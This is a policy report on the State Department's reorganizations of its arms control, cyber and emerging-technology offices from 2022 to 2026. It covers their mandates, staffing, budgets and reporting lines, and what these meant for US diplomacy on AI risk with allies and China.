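# The Reorganization of the US State Department's Arms Control and Technology Offices, and Its Effect on AI Risk Diplomacy

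## The State Department offices involved and what they can do about AI risk

The US State Department negotiates agreements with other governments and represents the United States in international bodies. In the 2020s this work has expanded to artificial intelligence, including rules for its military use, warnings between governments when something goes wrong, and talks with China. Between 2022 and 2026 the department also created, renamed, merged, split and closed the offices that handle the subject. These included arms control bureaus with roots in Cold War nuclear diplomacy and new offices for cyberspace and emerging technology.

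### How the department is built

The secretary of state heads the department. The *United States Department of State Org Chart* (2024) shows two deputy secretaries directly below the secretary. Below them are the under secretaries, traditionally six according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. Each under secretary oversees a group of bureaus, the department's main divisions. An assistant secretary usually leads each bureau, with several deputies. The specialists work in offices within the bureaus.

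The State Department has more than 30 bureaus, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Six are regional, and together with the Bureau of International Organization Affairs they oversee 279 posts abroad. Functional bureaus each handle one subject worldwide, such as counterterrorism. AI falls to the functional bureaus, which are weaker than the regional ones. In 2025 the department gave the regional bureaus more responsibilities and restructured or closed several functional ones.

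The functional bureaus that deal with weapons report to the Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security. People in the department call this official "T" and the bureaus the "T family". According to the State Department's *Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security*, a description from the first Trump administration, the under secretary oversees the negotiation and verification of arms control agreements and is a senior adviser to the president and the secretary of state. Thomas DiNanno, the current under secretary, told senators in March 2026 that the family had grown from three bureaus to five in July 2025, with a combined annual budget of $9.1 billion (DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*). Almost all of that is foreign assistance, so the figure is a poor guide to spending on arms control,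 let alone AI.

Special envoys work outside this ladder. A secretary or president appoints one for a single problem, often with direct access to the top. *Cyber Diplomacy* (Love-Grayer, 2025), testimony by Latesha Love-Grayer of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, says the technology envoy's office reported to the secretary, while the cyber bureau reported to a deputy secretary. The drawback is that an envoy's post lasts only as long as someone senior wants it. The first Trump administration moved envoys back into the regular bureaus.

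Rank matters largely because of how disputes between bureaus get settled. If a regional bureau wants warm relations with a country and an arms control bureau wants to press that country over its weapons, the two answer to different under secretaries, so unless they compromise, only a deputy secretary or the secretary can decide. Schwartz and Wier (2025), in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans*, argue that T has tended to lose such disputes. Their example is the Biden administration's decision, in its last days, to take three Indian nuclear entities off the export control list, which they think a stronger T might have prevented. That claim can't be tested, and both men are former nonproliferation officials with a natural sympathy for T. Their staffing comparison is stronger evidence. In fiscal year 2024, T's front office was the smallest among the policy under secretaries,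 and the next smallest was almost 50 percent larger.

State officials, however, told the GAO that raising cyber diplomacy to a bureau under an ambassador had brought senior support and cut through bureaucracy. They were judging their own reform, and the GAO did not measure its effect. Outsiders also took placement seriously. In 2020 one national commission wanted a planned cyber and technology bureau to report to the Under Secretary for Political Affairs, who oversees the regional bureaus, or to someone higher. Another, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, wanted it under T. *Cyber Diplomacy*, an earlier GAO report from January 2021, notes both proposals.

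Congress authorizes the State Department's structure and top posts through the State Department Basic Authorities Act of 1956, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State* explains. Within those limits, a secretary can rearrange bureaus after notifying Congress and waiting out a review period, which lasted 15 days in the 2005 and 2010 reorganizations. These requirements are easy to meet, and secretaries have often reorganized bureaus this way.

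### The reshuffles of 1999, 2005 and 2010

The Kennedy administration founded the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) as an independent body in 1961, and the Clinton administration merged it into the State Department in 1999. The administration agreed to the merger because Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, demanded the agency's end in exchange for allowing a vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to Golan-Vilella's *State Dept. Restructures Arms Control Bureaus*. The merger created the T under secretary, with separate bureaus for arms control (limits on the weapons states already hold) and nonproliferation (stopping weapons from spreading). Congress also authorized a bureau to check whether other states kept their agreements, which the department opened in December 1999.

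In 2005 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice merged the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus into the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation (ISN) because, she said, the arms race with the Soviet Union had ended and the danger now came from terrorists, hostile regimes and black-market dealers. Arms Control Today's *State Department Reorganization Advances* also cited sources familiar with an unpublished inspector general's evaluation, which found that the nonproliferation bureau had too much work and the arms control bureau too little. The merger cut two assistant secretaries to one and four deputies to three, none of whom was responsible for arms control. John Holum, who had been under secretary for arms control and international security (T) under Clinton, warned that the department would have "less horsepower and less clout" with other agencies and foreign governments.

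It is hard to tell whether he was right, partly because the department never set out how it would judge the result. The GAO concluded in 2009 that the reorganization had been unsystematic, with unclear objectives and no metrics, and that the department could not show it had met its own goals.

The Obama administration partly reversed the arrangement on 1 October 2010 by moving several ISN offices into the verification bureau, which it renamed Arms Control, Verification and Compliance (AVC). The department reasoned that a single bureau could build verification into agreements from the beginning. Senator Richard Lugar objected that the people who negotiate a treaty should not also judge compliance with it, since the Senate relies on that judgment when it votes. Congress took no action. Fewer than 35 of the two bureaus' roughly 325 employees moved.

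None of this concerned AI, but it left the department with AVC, the bureau that later took up military AI. The department renamed AVC in 2023 and merged it with ISN in 2025.

### What diplomats can do about AI risk

AI risk reduction is diplomacy meant to lower the chance of accidents, escalation, misuse or loss of control involving AI. It borrows from arms control. In a 2023 essay for the Aspen Institute, Bonnie Jenkins, then the T under secretary, described the core of arms control as working with other states to build guardrails and make the international system more predictable.

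In November 2026 President Trump and President Xi Jinping of China agreed on a norm, a shared rule of conduct that often has no legal force, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the agreement in a television interview, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later neither government had explained how the pledge would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

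In September, the two presidents had agreed to hold the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", a standing series of meetings on the risks and benefits of AI. US officials have used "super intelligence" to mean AI since that autumn, at Trump's direction, and the term does not imply AI beyond human ability. Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

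A notification channel lets one government warn another before the other side misreads an accident as an attack. The September summit produced one for AI incidents, though Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. The State Department already had experience with such channels through its arms control bureau, which ran the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. The Center provides secure communications with foreign governments to prevent misunderstandings that could lead to conflict (Future of Life Institute's *Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability*).

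Verification means checking that others do what they promised. The example here has to come from outside AI. US officials recently inspected China's Zhongshan station in Antarctica for compliance with the Antarctic Treaty, the first American inspection there since 2012. DiNanno has also promoted an AI system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons, but that plan uses AI to help inspect laboratories. Promises about AI itself are harder to verify, because a camera or a site visit can confirm that a building exists but cannot easily confirm that a human approved a decision made partly by software.

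Diplomats can negotiate rules, get to know their foreign counterparts, and set up communication channels before a crisis. They do not build or test AI models, and the Commerce Department, not the State Department, decides which advanced chips China may buy.

### Five questions for every case

A reorganization can strengthen that work, end it or leave it unchanged, and the new organization chart alone rarely shows which. The offices' capacity to do it depends on the answers to five questions.

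1. Does an office have the mandate? In the State Department's *Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability* (2024), the mission of the renamed arms control bureau included promoting responsible behavior with military AI. Without such a line an office has a weak claim to the subject when another bureau wants it. The wording counts as well. The newer Bureau of Emerging Threats has the job of countering adversaries' malicious use of AI, which is different work from agreeing on rules with them.

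2. Does it have people who know the subject? The ambassador who led the cyber bureau told the GAO that it would struggle to compete with private companies for skilled staff. Treaty experience is scarce in another way, because it takes years to acquire and leaves with the person.

3. How high does it report? Holum's warning about clout belongs here. So does the cyber bureau's direct line to a deputy secretary, which the GAO thought the 2025 reorganization might cost it, as reported in Nextgov's *Watchdog cites potential improvements for State's cyber diplomacy office amid agency reorg* (2025).

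4. Is a process running? This means meetings with dates and counterparts, or a channel that someone staffs. An office can exist without one. After the 2005 merger took legal effect on 13 September the changes were at first "largely in name only", in the words of Boese, in *State Department Announces Reorganization*, because no offices had moved.

5. Does the White House use it? John Wolf, a former assistant secretary for nonproliferation, said of the 2005 merger that the arrangement of the "deck chairs" mattered less than who was captain. Schwartz and Wier make a related complaint about both parties: presidents have given major negotiations to envoys outside T, who sometimes ignored T's specialists.

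Wolf's point probably deserves the most weight, because an office with a clear mandate, good staff and a high rank still achieves little if the president sends somebody else. Whether the White House uses an office is also the hardest condition to observe from outside. Organization charts and budgets are a fair guide to mandate, staff and rank, but White House use shows up mainly in who takes part in negotiations and who announces the result. The Treasury secretary announced the November 2026 agreement, which suggests that the White House relied on Treasury rather than the State Department, but it is not clear from the announcement who prepared the text.

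### Timeline, 2022–2026

- **April 2022:** The department creates the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (CDP).
- **January 2023:** It adds the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology (S/TECH).
- **February 2023:** The United States launches the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding set of commitments. The first REAIM summit, an international meeting on responsible military AI, takes place the same month; others follow in 2024 and 2026.
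- **13 November 2023:** AVC becomes the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability (ADS), according to Global Security Review's *The Bureau of Arms Control, Verification, and Compliance Has Been Renamed*.
- **14 May 2024:** US and Chinese officials hold their first government talks on AI, in Geneva.
- **16 November 2024:** President Biden and Xi affirm that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
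- **22 April 2025:** Secretary of State Marco Rubio announces a reorganization, as described by Kimball (2025), in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*. It includes a new Bureau of Emerging Threats (ET).
- **29 May 2025:** The department sends Congress the plan, which affects about 300 bureaus and offices, by the count in The Foreign Service Journal's *State Department Unveils Reorganization Plan* (2025).
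- **July 2025:** The department lays off staff through a reduction in force, the formal procedure for abolishing positions.
- **July 2025:** ADS and ISN merge into the Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation (ACN).
- **During 2025:** The department splits up CDP and announces the elimination of S/TECH.
- **October 2025:** DiNanno becomes under secretary (ICDS's *Thomas G. DiNanno*).
- **February 2026:** New START, the treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expires.
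- **March 2026:** The department formally launches ET, nearly a year after announcing it, as Computer Weekly reported.
- **May 2026:** Bessent says there would be no AI discussions with China if China led the technology race, in an interview reported by Lawder.
- **26 September 2026:** The United States and China announce the AI incident channel and faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)).
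- **19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; the next day Bessent announces their agreement on human involvement in military AI decisions.

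## Creating the cyber bureau and the technology envoy's office, 2022–2023

Secretary of State Antony Blinken proposed the State Department's two new technology offices in October 2021 as part of a single reform. The department opened the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (CDP) in April 2022 and the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology (S/TECH) in January 2023. AI was at first a small part of the case for creating them, but by late 2023 the ambassador who oversaw both was explaining American AI diplomacy to the Senate.

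### Scattered work and pressure from Congress

Before 2022, several parts of the department shared responsibility for cyber and digital policy. The Office of the Coordinator for Cyber Issues, created in 2011, led cyber diplomacy. A division of the economic bureau handled telecommunications and internet policy, the human rights bureau worked on internet freedom, and the law enforcement bureau worked on cybercrime. The arms control bureau also had a role, according to a January 2024 GAO audit. These bureaus answered to three under secretaries.

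Many in Congress wanted a single office. The House passed one version of a Cyber Diplomacy Act in the 2017–2018 Congress, and members introduced another in January 2019 that would have combined cybersecurity, the digital economy and internet freedom. That June the department proposed a narrower Bureau of Cyberspace Security and Emerging Technologies, with 80 employees and $20.8 million, that would report to the under secretary for arms control, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. This would have placed the security side of emerging technology in the T family, alongside the arms control bureau, and left the digital economy with the economic bureau.

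The GAO criticized this plan twice. In September 2020 it found that the department had not consulted the other agencies that work on cyber diplomacy. Secretary Mike Pompeo approved the bureau in January 2021, at the end of the first Trump administration, and later that month the GAO reported that the department had shown no evidence to justify it. According to MeriTalk's *State Must Provide Sufficient Evidence for CSET, GAO Says*, a memo on the decision did not specify how the new bureau and the economic bureau would reach common positions.

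The Biden administration responded to the criticism by consulting the Departments of Defense, Commerce and Homeland Security and the National Security Council in May and June 2021. The State Department also studied its own gaps in staff and skills. Deputy Secretary McKeon (2021) told Congress that the proposal for a bureau and an envoy came from that review. Blinken announced both in his speech *Modernizing American Foreign Policy* and said they would report to Deputy Secretary Wendy Sherman "for at least the first year". This placed the bureau higher in the department than either of the positions the two national commissions had argued over. Senator Angus King, who co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, welcomed the decision. Nextgov's *Blinken announces new cyber bureau at State* (2021) noted that the commission had recommended a bureau.

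Pompeo's cyber bureau covered security. Blinken's bureau, CDP, also covered telecommunications and internet freedom, and it left the T family without a cyber bureau. Politico Pro's *The State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy* understates the change by describing CDP as Pompeo's bureau with a new name and mostly the same responsibilities.

### Inside the cyber bureau

CDP began work on 4 April 2022 by merging three existing teams, according to The Record's *State Department launches new cyber bureau*. Jennifer Bachus, a career diplomat, ran it until the Senate confirmed Nathaniel Fick as ambassador-at-large that September. Fick was a former Marine who had led a cybersecurity software company. The GAO's January 2024 audit gave the staff of the three policy units:

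- International Cyberspace Security, with 37 people, led diplomacy on the stability and security of cyberspace, including at the United Nations.
- International Information and Communications Policy, also with 37, worked on 5G networks, telecommunications licensing and supply chains.
- Digital Freedom, with six, worked on privacy, human rights and internet freedom.

A fourth unit handled planning, communications and foreign assistance. None of the four had AI as its subject.

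The department gave CDP $18 million and 92 positions in fiscal year 2022. The GAO's figures for fiscal year 2023 differ. Its 2024 audit gives $21 million, while Love-Grayer's April 2025 testimony gives about $24 million and 108 positions, which it also gives for 2024. By either budget figure, the bureau was small for its remit. In its first year it had only 12 more positions and less money than Pompeo's plan called for, though it had a much wider field to cover.

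The GAO checked the reform against eight practices it recommends for reorganizations, such as naming a responsible leader, setting milestones and planning the workforce, and found that the department had addressed all of them. The 2005 merger of the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus had done far worse by the GAO's standards. But the practices concern how an agency manages change, and following them does not guarantee diplomatic results. In April 2025 the GAO said it was too early to tell whether CDP was making measurable progress on its strategy.

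The audit also found that CDP needed more staff to meet its growth plans and training for the staff it had. Its officials were still working out how to divide work within the department and with other agencies, partly because the department had deliberately left responsibility for cyber issues shared. CDP surveyed skill levels in November 2022 and started a course for diplomats, aiming to have a trained cyber and digital officer at every embassy by the end of 2024. By March 2025 it had trained more than 250 people, nearly as many as the department has posts abroad. The course covered cyber and digital policy as a whole, and the GAO did not report how much of it dealt with AI.

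### What the Cyber Diplomacy Act requires

Congress wrote CDP into law in December 2022 as part of the annual defense authorization act. The provisions, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code (*Foreign Relations and Intercourse*), establish the bureau and require a head with the rank of ambassador, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Under the law, "the head of the Bureau shall report to the Deputy Secretary of State."

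As an exception, the secretary may move the bureau's reporting line to an under secretary or anyone more senior. At least 15 days beforehand, the secretary must consult the Senate Foreign Relations and House Foreign Affairs committees, which do not have to agree, and send them a report. The report must justify the change, explain how it will help the bureau do its job, and confirm that the secretary sought the views of other agencies and of the department's own bureaus.

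The executive cannot abolish CDP or make it report to an official ranked below an under secretary without a new law. It can move the bureau to any under secretary, including T, on two weeks' notice. It can also leave the ambassador's post empty for long periods, because the Act sets no deadline for a nomination. The section that creates the bureau does not mention the policy units or set a minimum staff, so the ordinary rules on reorganizing bureaus govern CDP's internal structure. In June 2023 Politico Pro reported that the bureau was "no longer in danger of being reorganized or phased out". The Act supported the claim about phasing out but not the one about reorganization, and in 2025 the department split the bureau up.

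The Act does not mention AI in its description of the bureau's work. The section lists 20 duties for CDP's head, including internet governance, data flows, telecommunications security and responses to cyber incidents. AI could count as a "digital issue" or fall under the last item, which covers "such other matters as the Secretary of State may assign". A future secretary could therefore take AI away from CDP without breaking the law. The special hiring power, which lets the secretary appoint up to 25 people outside the normal competitive process, does not mention AI either. It applies to "cyber positions" and caps their pay at a level senior AI specialists can easily exceed in private companies.

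Congress continued to expand the bureau's resources. In December 2023, it created a foreign assistance fund for cyberspace and digital connectivity, which Fick (2024) welcomed in *Statement for the Record* as a way to act faster. In December 2024, it put CDP in charge of the department's regional technology officer program, authorized at up to $25 million a year, according to the U.S. Code.

### The technology envoy's office

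S/TECH had no such law behind it. The secretary created the office, which opened on 3 January 2023. The State Department's *Establishing the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023) described it as a center of expertise on biotechnology, advanced computing, AI and quantum information technologies that would develop policy and deal with foreign partners. The mission statement posted in the office's first months, *Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology*, set out a strategy to further America's "competitive advantages" and made S/TECH the department's focal point for "strategic competition" and for cooperation with allies, but did not include risk.

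When the department launched the office, it named no envoy, only a deputy envoy, Seth Center, to set it up. The department does not appear to have appointed a permanent envoy afterwards. Center was still acting envoy in May 2024, when he helped lead the US delegation to the first AI talks with China, in Geneva. The office was small, but its exact size is hard to establish because the GAO's staff and budget figures cover CDP but not S/TECH.

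An acting head is a weakness in diplomacy because foreign ministries pay attention to rank. The rules for envoys may partly explain the vacancy. A law that took effect the day S/TECH opened requires Senate consent for any special envoy who exercises significant legal authority, and 15 days' notice to Congress for one who does not. The department could have used the second route throughout 2023 and 2024, however, so the law alone cannot explain the vacancy.

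Accounts also differ on whom the office answered to. At the launch, FedScoop's *State Department launches special envoy focused on diplomacy and emerging tech* stated that Center would report to Sherman through Fick, and the GAO's 2024 audit described the same arrangement. The GAO's 2025 testimony describes S/TECH as reporting directly to the secretary. The reporting line may have changed, or the testimony may reflect the office's formal place within the Office of the Secretary. For 2023, the evidence favors the line through Fick, who told senators that November that he oversaw both the cyber bureau and the envoy's office.

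### What the offices did on AI

Fick's double role makes it hard to credit AI work to one office or the other. In his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Statement for the Record* (Fick 2023), he spoke of "my team" throughout. He said its task was to align approaches to AI governance, harness the benefits of AI and mitigate its risks, while encouraging American innovation.

The fullest later account is the State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* of May 2024, whose preparation CDP led. The Act had required such a strategy by 23 December 2023, so it came more than four months late. Its central idea was "digital solidarity", meaning that governments with shared goals help each other build capacity and respond to attacks. It had four areas of action:

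1. building open and secure digital infrastructure;
2. aligning the rules that partner countries set for data and digital technology;
3. promoting responsible state behavior in cyberspace;
4. strengthening partners' skills and defenses.

AI came mainly under the second. The table sorts the work by purpose.

| Purpose | Work on AI | Who took part | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Seeking wider acceptance of the G7's October 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI | Fick's offices | Fick (2023) |
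| Risk | Attending the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 | Fick | Fick (2023) |
| Risk | Helping foreign partners prepare for disruption of critical infrastructure by faulty or malicious AI | The department, with Homeland Security | State Department |
| Risk | Planning a task force to detect and label AI-generated content | The department, with other agencies | State Department |
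| Standards | Seeking common approaches to AI with the European Union | Fick's offices | Fick (2023) |
| Standards | Preparing a framework for managing AI's risks to human rights | The department, with the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and science agencies | State Department |
| Development | Committing $15 million to AI projects that serve the UN's development goals | The department, with private investors | Fick (2023) |
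| Development | Funding a Responsible AI Roadmap for Southeast Asian policymakers | CDP, with USAID | Fick (2024) |
| Promotion | Holding technology dialogues with India, South Korea and Singapore that covered AI | Fick's offices, with the White House | Fick (2024) |

The work on AI risk mostly spread commitments that had begun elsewhere, which is a normal and useful job for diplomats. In July 2023 the White House secured voluntary safety commitments from seven leading AI companies, and eight more joined in September. The G7 code drew heavily on these. Under the code, developers should test for risks before and after release, protect their systems from theft, and share information about incidents. Britain organized the Bletchley summit, where the United States and 27 other countries, including China, signed a declaration encouraging developers of the most advanced AI to be open about their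 work. But the code is addressed to companies, and neither text requires governments to warn each other about accidents.

The strategy's list of AI dangers helps explain this emphasis. Its section on AI covers inequality, discrimination, loss of privacy, disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and military uses without proper safeguards. It omits loss of control over AI systems and the chance that one military misreads the actions of another's AI. The section on cyberspace, by contrast, discusses avoiding unwanted escalation at length.

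AI was also a minor item in CDP's spending. The GAO listed 11 agreements under which CDP paid other agencies for help, and none was for AI. The largest was worth $50 million and was for defending civilian networks abroad. A separate law gave the department $500 million over five years for secure telecommunications and semiconductor supply chains, and CDP received part of it. The $15 million for AI development projects was modest by comparison, although Fick said private investors had more than matched it.

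In July 2025 the CyberScoop opinion article *By gutting its cyber staff, State Department ignores congressional directives* claimed that "by all accounts" the consolidation had made CDP successful. Its best example is a system for sending experts to a partner country within two days of a cyberattack. That is good evidence that CDP worked as a cyber bureau, but the record on AI is thinner. There were many meetings and joint texts but, apart from the Geneva talks, little direct contact with China, the rival whose AI worried Washington most.

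### Where the mandates overlapped

CDP officials acknowledged to the GAO that their work overlapped with S/TECH's, for instance where AI policy involved internet governance. CDP was meant to handle the broad digital agenda, and S/TECH the partnerships on new technologies. AI fell under both, so the division depended on Fick, the ambassador in charge of both offices, who could decide which one handled an issue. His authority was probably a better safeguard against duplication than anything in the offices' mandates.

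Fick had no such power over the arms control bureau, which kept responsibility for military AI, including the Political Declaration. CDP's strategy nevertheless presented the Declaration as part of the department's AI diplomacy. The two bureaus already overlapped on cyber issues, because the department's strategic plan for 2022–2026 made CDP a lead on some goals in coordination with the arms control bureau. Fick also worked with the assistant secretary for nonproliferation and with Commerce's export control chief on sanctions against governments that misused technology.

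CDP and the arms control offices overlapped most in their methods. CDP's cyberspace security unit worked on UN norms for state conduct online and on confidence-building measures, which are practical steps that make governments less likely to misread each other's actions. Arms control diplomats do similar work on weapons. By 2023 the department had two groups with relevant experience, under different chiefs, and a third office that covered AI but whose mission was competition.

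In 2024, CDP had the contacts for cyber incidents, S/TECH had the remit for AI, and the arms control bureau ran the center for urgent messages between governments. If a company's AI system had damaged a foreign power grid that year, and that country's government had suspected a deliberate attack, the three might have disagreed about who should lead. The question would then have gone to a deputy secretary. Officials told the GAO that the bureaus sorted out roles case by case for everyday overlaps, and that this had so far kept them out of conflict.

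## Renaming the arms control bureau in November 2023

On 13 November 2023, while its new technology offices were still getting established, the State Department renamed the older bureau that handled military AI. The Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance (AVC) became the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability (ADS). Accounts often date the change to 2024, the bureau's first full year as ADS. The error is understandable, since Daryl Kimball and Carol Giacomo still called the bureau "recently renamed" in *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024), their Arms Control Today interview with its head, Assistant Secretary Mallory Stewart.

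Knowing the exact date helps in comparing the bureau before and after the change. Fiscal year 2023 ended six weeks before it, on 30 September, and most of fiscal year 2024 came after it.

### The official text

The department explained the change in a press release, which the Russian state news agency Sputnik quoted in *US State Dept. Says Renamed Its Bureau of Arms Control* (2023). The department said the new name "reflects the full scope of this Bureau's long-standing work" and its role in meeting challenges from new security technologies. It added that the bureau's core functions would stay the same.

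The bureau would continue to negotiate, carry out and verify arms control agreements. It would also handle missile defense, risk reduction, crisis communications and extended deterrence, the US promise to defend its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The bureau already held regular talks on extended deterrence with Australia, Japan and South Korea.

According to the announcement, as quoted in Global Security Review, the bureau would also tackle security challenges "relating to artificial intelligence, biotechnology, and quantum computing" and help set norms of responsible behavior in outer space, in cyberspace and with AI. The mention of cyberspace added to the bureau's overlap with the cyber bureau (CDP) by giving it a written claim to the same subject.

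Curtis McGiffin's article in Global Security Review described the technology work as something the bureau would now "assume". For AI, that is misleading, because the announcement added existing work to the bureau's official description. The United States had launched the Political Declaration on military AI nine months earlier, and the bureau had led the effort to win other governments' support for it.

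The bureau's chapter in the State Department's *Congressional Budget Justification* (2024), the budget request sent to Congress in March 2024, describes the AI work in some detail but doesn't mention biotechnology or quantum computing. The State Department's July 2024 mission statement lists AI and quantum computing but not biotechnology.

### Duties that did not change

The new title dropped the words "verification" and "compliance," but the bureau's duties still rested on the 1999 law behind it. That law had remained in force when the bureau's name changed in 2006, according to the State Department's *Assistant Secretaries of State for Arms Control, Verification, and Compliance*, and again in 2010. The department could not repeal the law by renaming the bureau, and it did not suggest that it wanted to.

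The bureau continued to verify agreements, report on whether other countries complied with them, and work with the intelligence agencies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability (ADS)*. Better verification remained one of the bureau's five strategic goals in the 2024 budget request. The bureau also kept the Key Verification Assets Fund, which pays for research on verification technology.

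The emphasis changed somewhat. The July 2024 mission statement uses neither "verification" nor "compliance", although the November 2023 announcement had included both ideas. It gives more space to stability, deterrence and responsible behavior, and does not mention that the bureau judged whether other governments kept their promises.

The National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center also stayed where it was. It operates around the clock in seven languages and exchanges more than 9,000 government messages a year with over 55 foreign partners. It has dedicated secure links to Russia and other countries. The messages include notices of missile and space launches, major military exercises and the destruction of chemical weapons.

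The department's examples of the Center's work also included international cyberattacks but not AI incidents, and the renaming did not add them.

### Treaties under strain

The department did not link the new name to the state of arms control, but the timing hints at a connection. Russia had already suspended New START, its last remaining nuclear arms treaty with the United States. On 2 November 2023 President Putin withdrew Russia's ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests. Five days later, according to an Arms Control Association news digest, Russia's exit from the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe took effect and NATO announced that its members would suspend the treaty.

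A month before the renaming, Jenkins (2023), the under secretary who oversaw the bureau, wrote in *Revitalizing Arms Control* that Russia had violated nearly every arms control agreement it had joined. She said the department was responding by updating its "toolkit", including with emerging technologies. Pranay Vaddi, the senior White House official for arms control, said at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that Russia was "shedding arms control frameworks left and right" and that policy on both deterrence and arms control had to take this into account (CSIS, *The U.S. Arms Control Agenda*).

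Stewart did not explain the new name in her April 2024 interview with Kimball and Giacomo, who did not ask about it, but her comments on New START are helpful. Verification remained a legal duty, but she said that without the treaty in operation, the United States could not carry out its verification procedures and had less confidence in its judgments about Russian compliance.

That probably made the old title look dated. Interest in deterrence was also growing in Washington. In October 2023 a commission appointed by Congress had urged the government to plan for a larger nuclear force, and to settle its strategy toward Russia and China before deciding what arms limits to seek. Two days after the renaming, the secretary of state's advisory board published a report on deterrence in a world with several major nuclear powers. None of this proves why the department chose the word "deterrence".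 Its stated reason, that the old title covered only part of the bureau's work, is also true.

### Who welcomed it

McGiffin, a retired Air Force colonel at the National Institute for Deterrence Studies, congratulated the bureau. He read the new name as recognition that nuclear deterrence helps to keep the world stable. He also wanted the bureau to judge itself differently. Signing many agreements was no measure of success, he argued, and an agreement would fail unless it met three conditions:

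1. It satisfies the security needs of every party.
2. It has rigorous and regular verification.
3. All the parties want it equally.

The second condition fits poorly with his welcome, since the department had just taken "verification" out of the title. The condition is also hard for AI diplomacy to meet. The Political Declaration has no inspections, so under McGiffin's rule it would be likely to fail.

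Stewart's position was closer to McGiffin's than the two camps' reputations suggest. She told Kimball and Giacomo that a legally binding agreement needs common definitions and some way to ensure compliance, and that governments had not yet agreed even on what AI is. She and McGiffin differed over what to do in the meantime. She thought governments should begin with voluntary norms and work toward binding ones, while McGiffin expected parties to cheat on any agreement that lacked verification.

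The Arms Control Association, a leading American group in the field, used the bureau's new name without criticism in its November 2023 digest, even though the name dropped two words that described the bureau's watchdog role and added one associated with nuclear weapons. It did so again in *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024), its press release on the Stewart interview. Kimball, the group's executive director, conducted the interview and had an obvious opportunity to raise the name change.

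John Holum criticized the 2005 merger, and Senator Lugar criticized the 2010 reorganization. Both changes moved offices or cut senior posts. The 2023 change did neither, which may be why it drew little opposition.

China was another possible audience for the new name. Stewart had met her Chinese counterpart, Sun Xiaobo, on 6 November, a week before the renaming, for the first such talks in several years. By April 2024 the two sides had not met again. Stewart blamed a basic disagreement over transparency, which Washington sees as stabilizing, and said that China had not taken up even modest American proposals, such as advance notice of missile tests. Neither she nor the Arms Control Association linked the lack of further talks to the bureau's name.

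### The effect on AI work

In a June analysis of the plan to merge ADS with the nonproliferation bureau, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that funding and support for staff would matter much more than how the department arranged its bureaus. The name change can be judged by the same measures. The figures below come from the department's 2024 budget request.

| | Fiscal year 2023, as AVC | Fiscal year 2024, mostly as ADS (estimate) | Fiscal year 2025 (request) |
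|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau's total funds | $36.9 million | $36.9 million | $41.3 million |
| Bureau's total positions | 138 | 138 | 138 |
| Positions in the risk reduction center | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Positions in the Office of Emerging Security Challenges, which covered AI | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Positions in the Office of Verification, Planning, and Outreach | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Positions in the Office of Strategic Stability and Deterrence | 8 | 8 | 8 |

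Most of the remaining positions were in the front office, in delegations to international bodies such as the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, and in offices for chemical and biological weapons, multilateral and nuclear affairs, and regional security. Civil servants held 111 of the bureau's 138 positions. They usually stay in one field longer than Foreign Service officers, who rotate between assignments, so the bureau relied heavily on them for treaty experience.

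The flat total for 2024 is weaker evidence than it looks because the department probably carried the previous year's numbers forward. Its estimate matches the 2023 figure to the nearest thousand dollars, and so do its estimates for the budget bureau and the protocol office. The position counts may also include vacant posts. The 2025 request is more informative because it shows what the department wanted for the bureau after renaming it, and the department requested no additional positions.

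The reported drop in the AI office's funds, from $5.8 million in 2023 to $4.6 million in 2024, does not show that the department cut spending on AI just as the bureau officially embraced new technology. The 2024 figures work out to about $269,000 per position in nearly every unit, so the department seems to have divided the bureau's total among its units by headcount.

Most of the $4.4 million increase requested for 2025 was for pay raises and shared costs such as buildings and computer systems, which left about $1 million for new activity. The department wanted nearly all of that for arms control with Russia and China, including a possible successor to New START and greater openness about China's nuclear forces. It planned for delegations of 10 to 15 bureau staff, with lawyers and interpreters, and expected long negotiations. Another $50,000 was for the advisory board. The request included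 no new money specifically for AI.

The 17 people in the Office of Emerging Security Challenges did not all work on AI, because the office was also responsible for space security, missile defense cooperation, the polar regions and stability in cyberspace. The department did not publish a separate count for AI. Even if a third of the office had worked on AI, that would have been about six people to deal with dozens of governments, far fewer than CDP had for cyberspace security.

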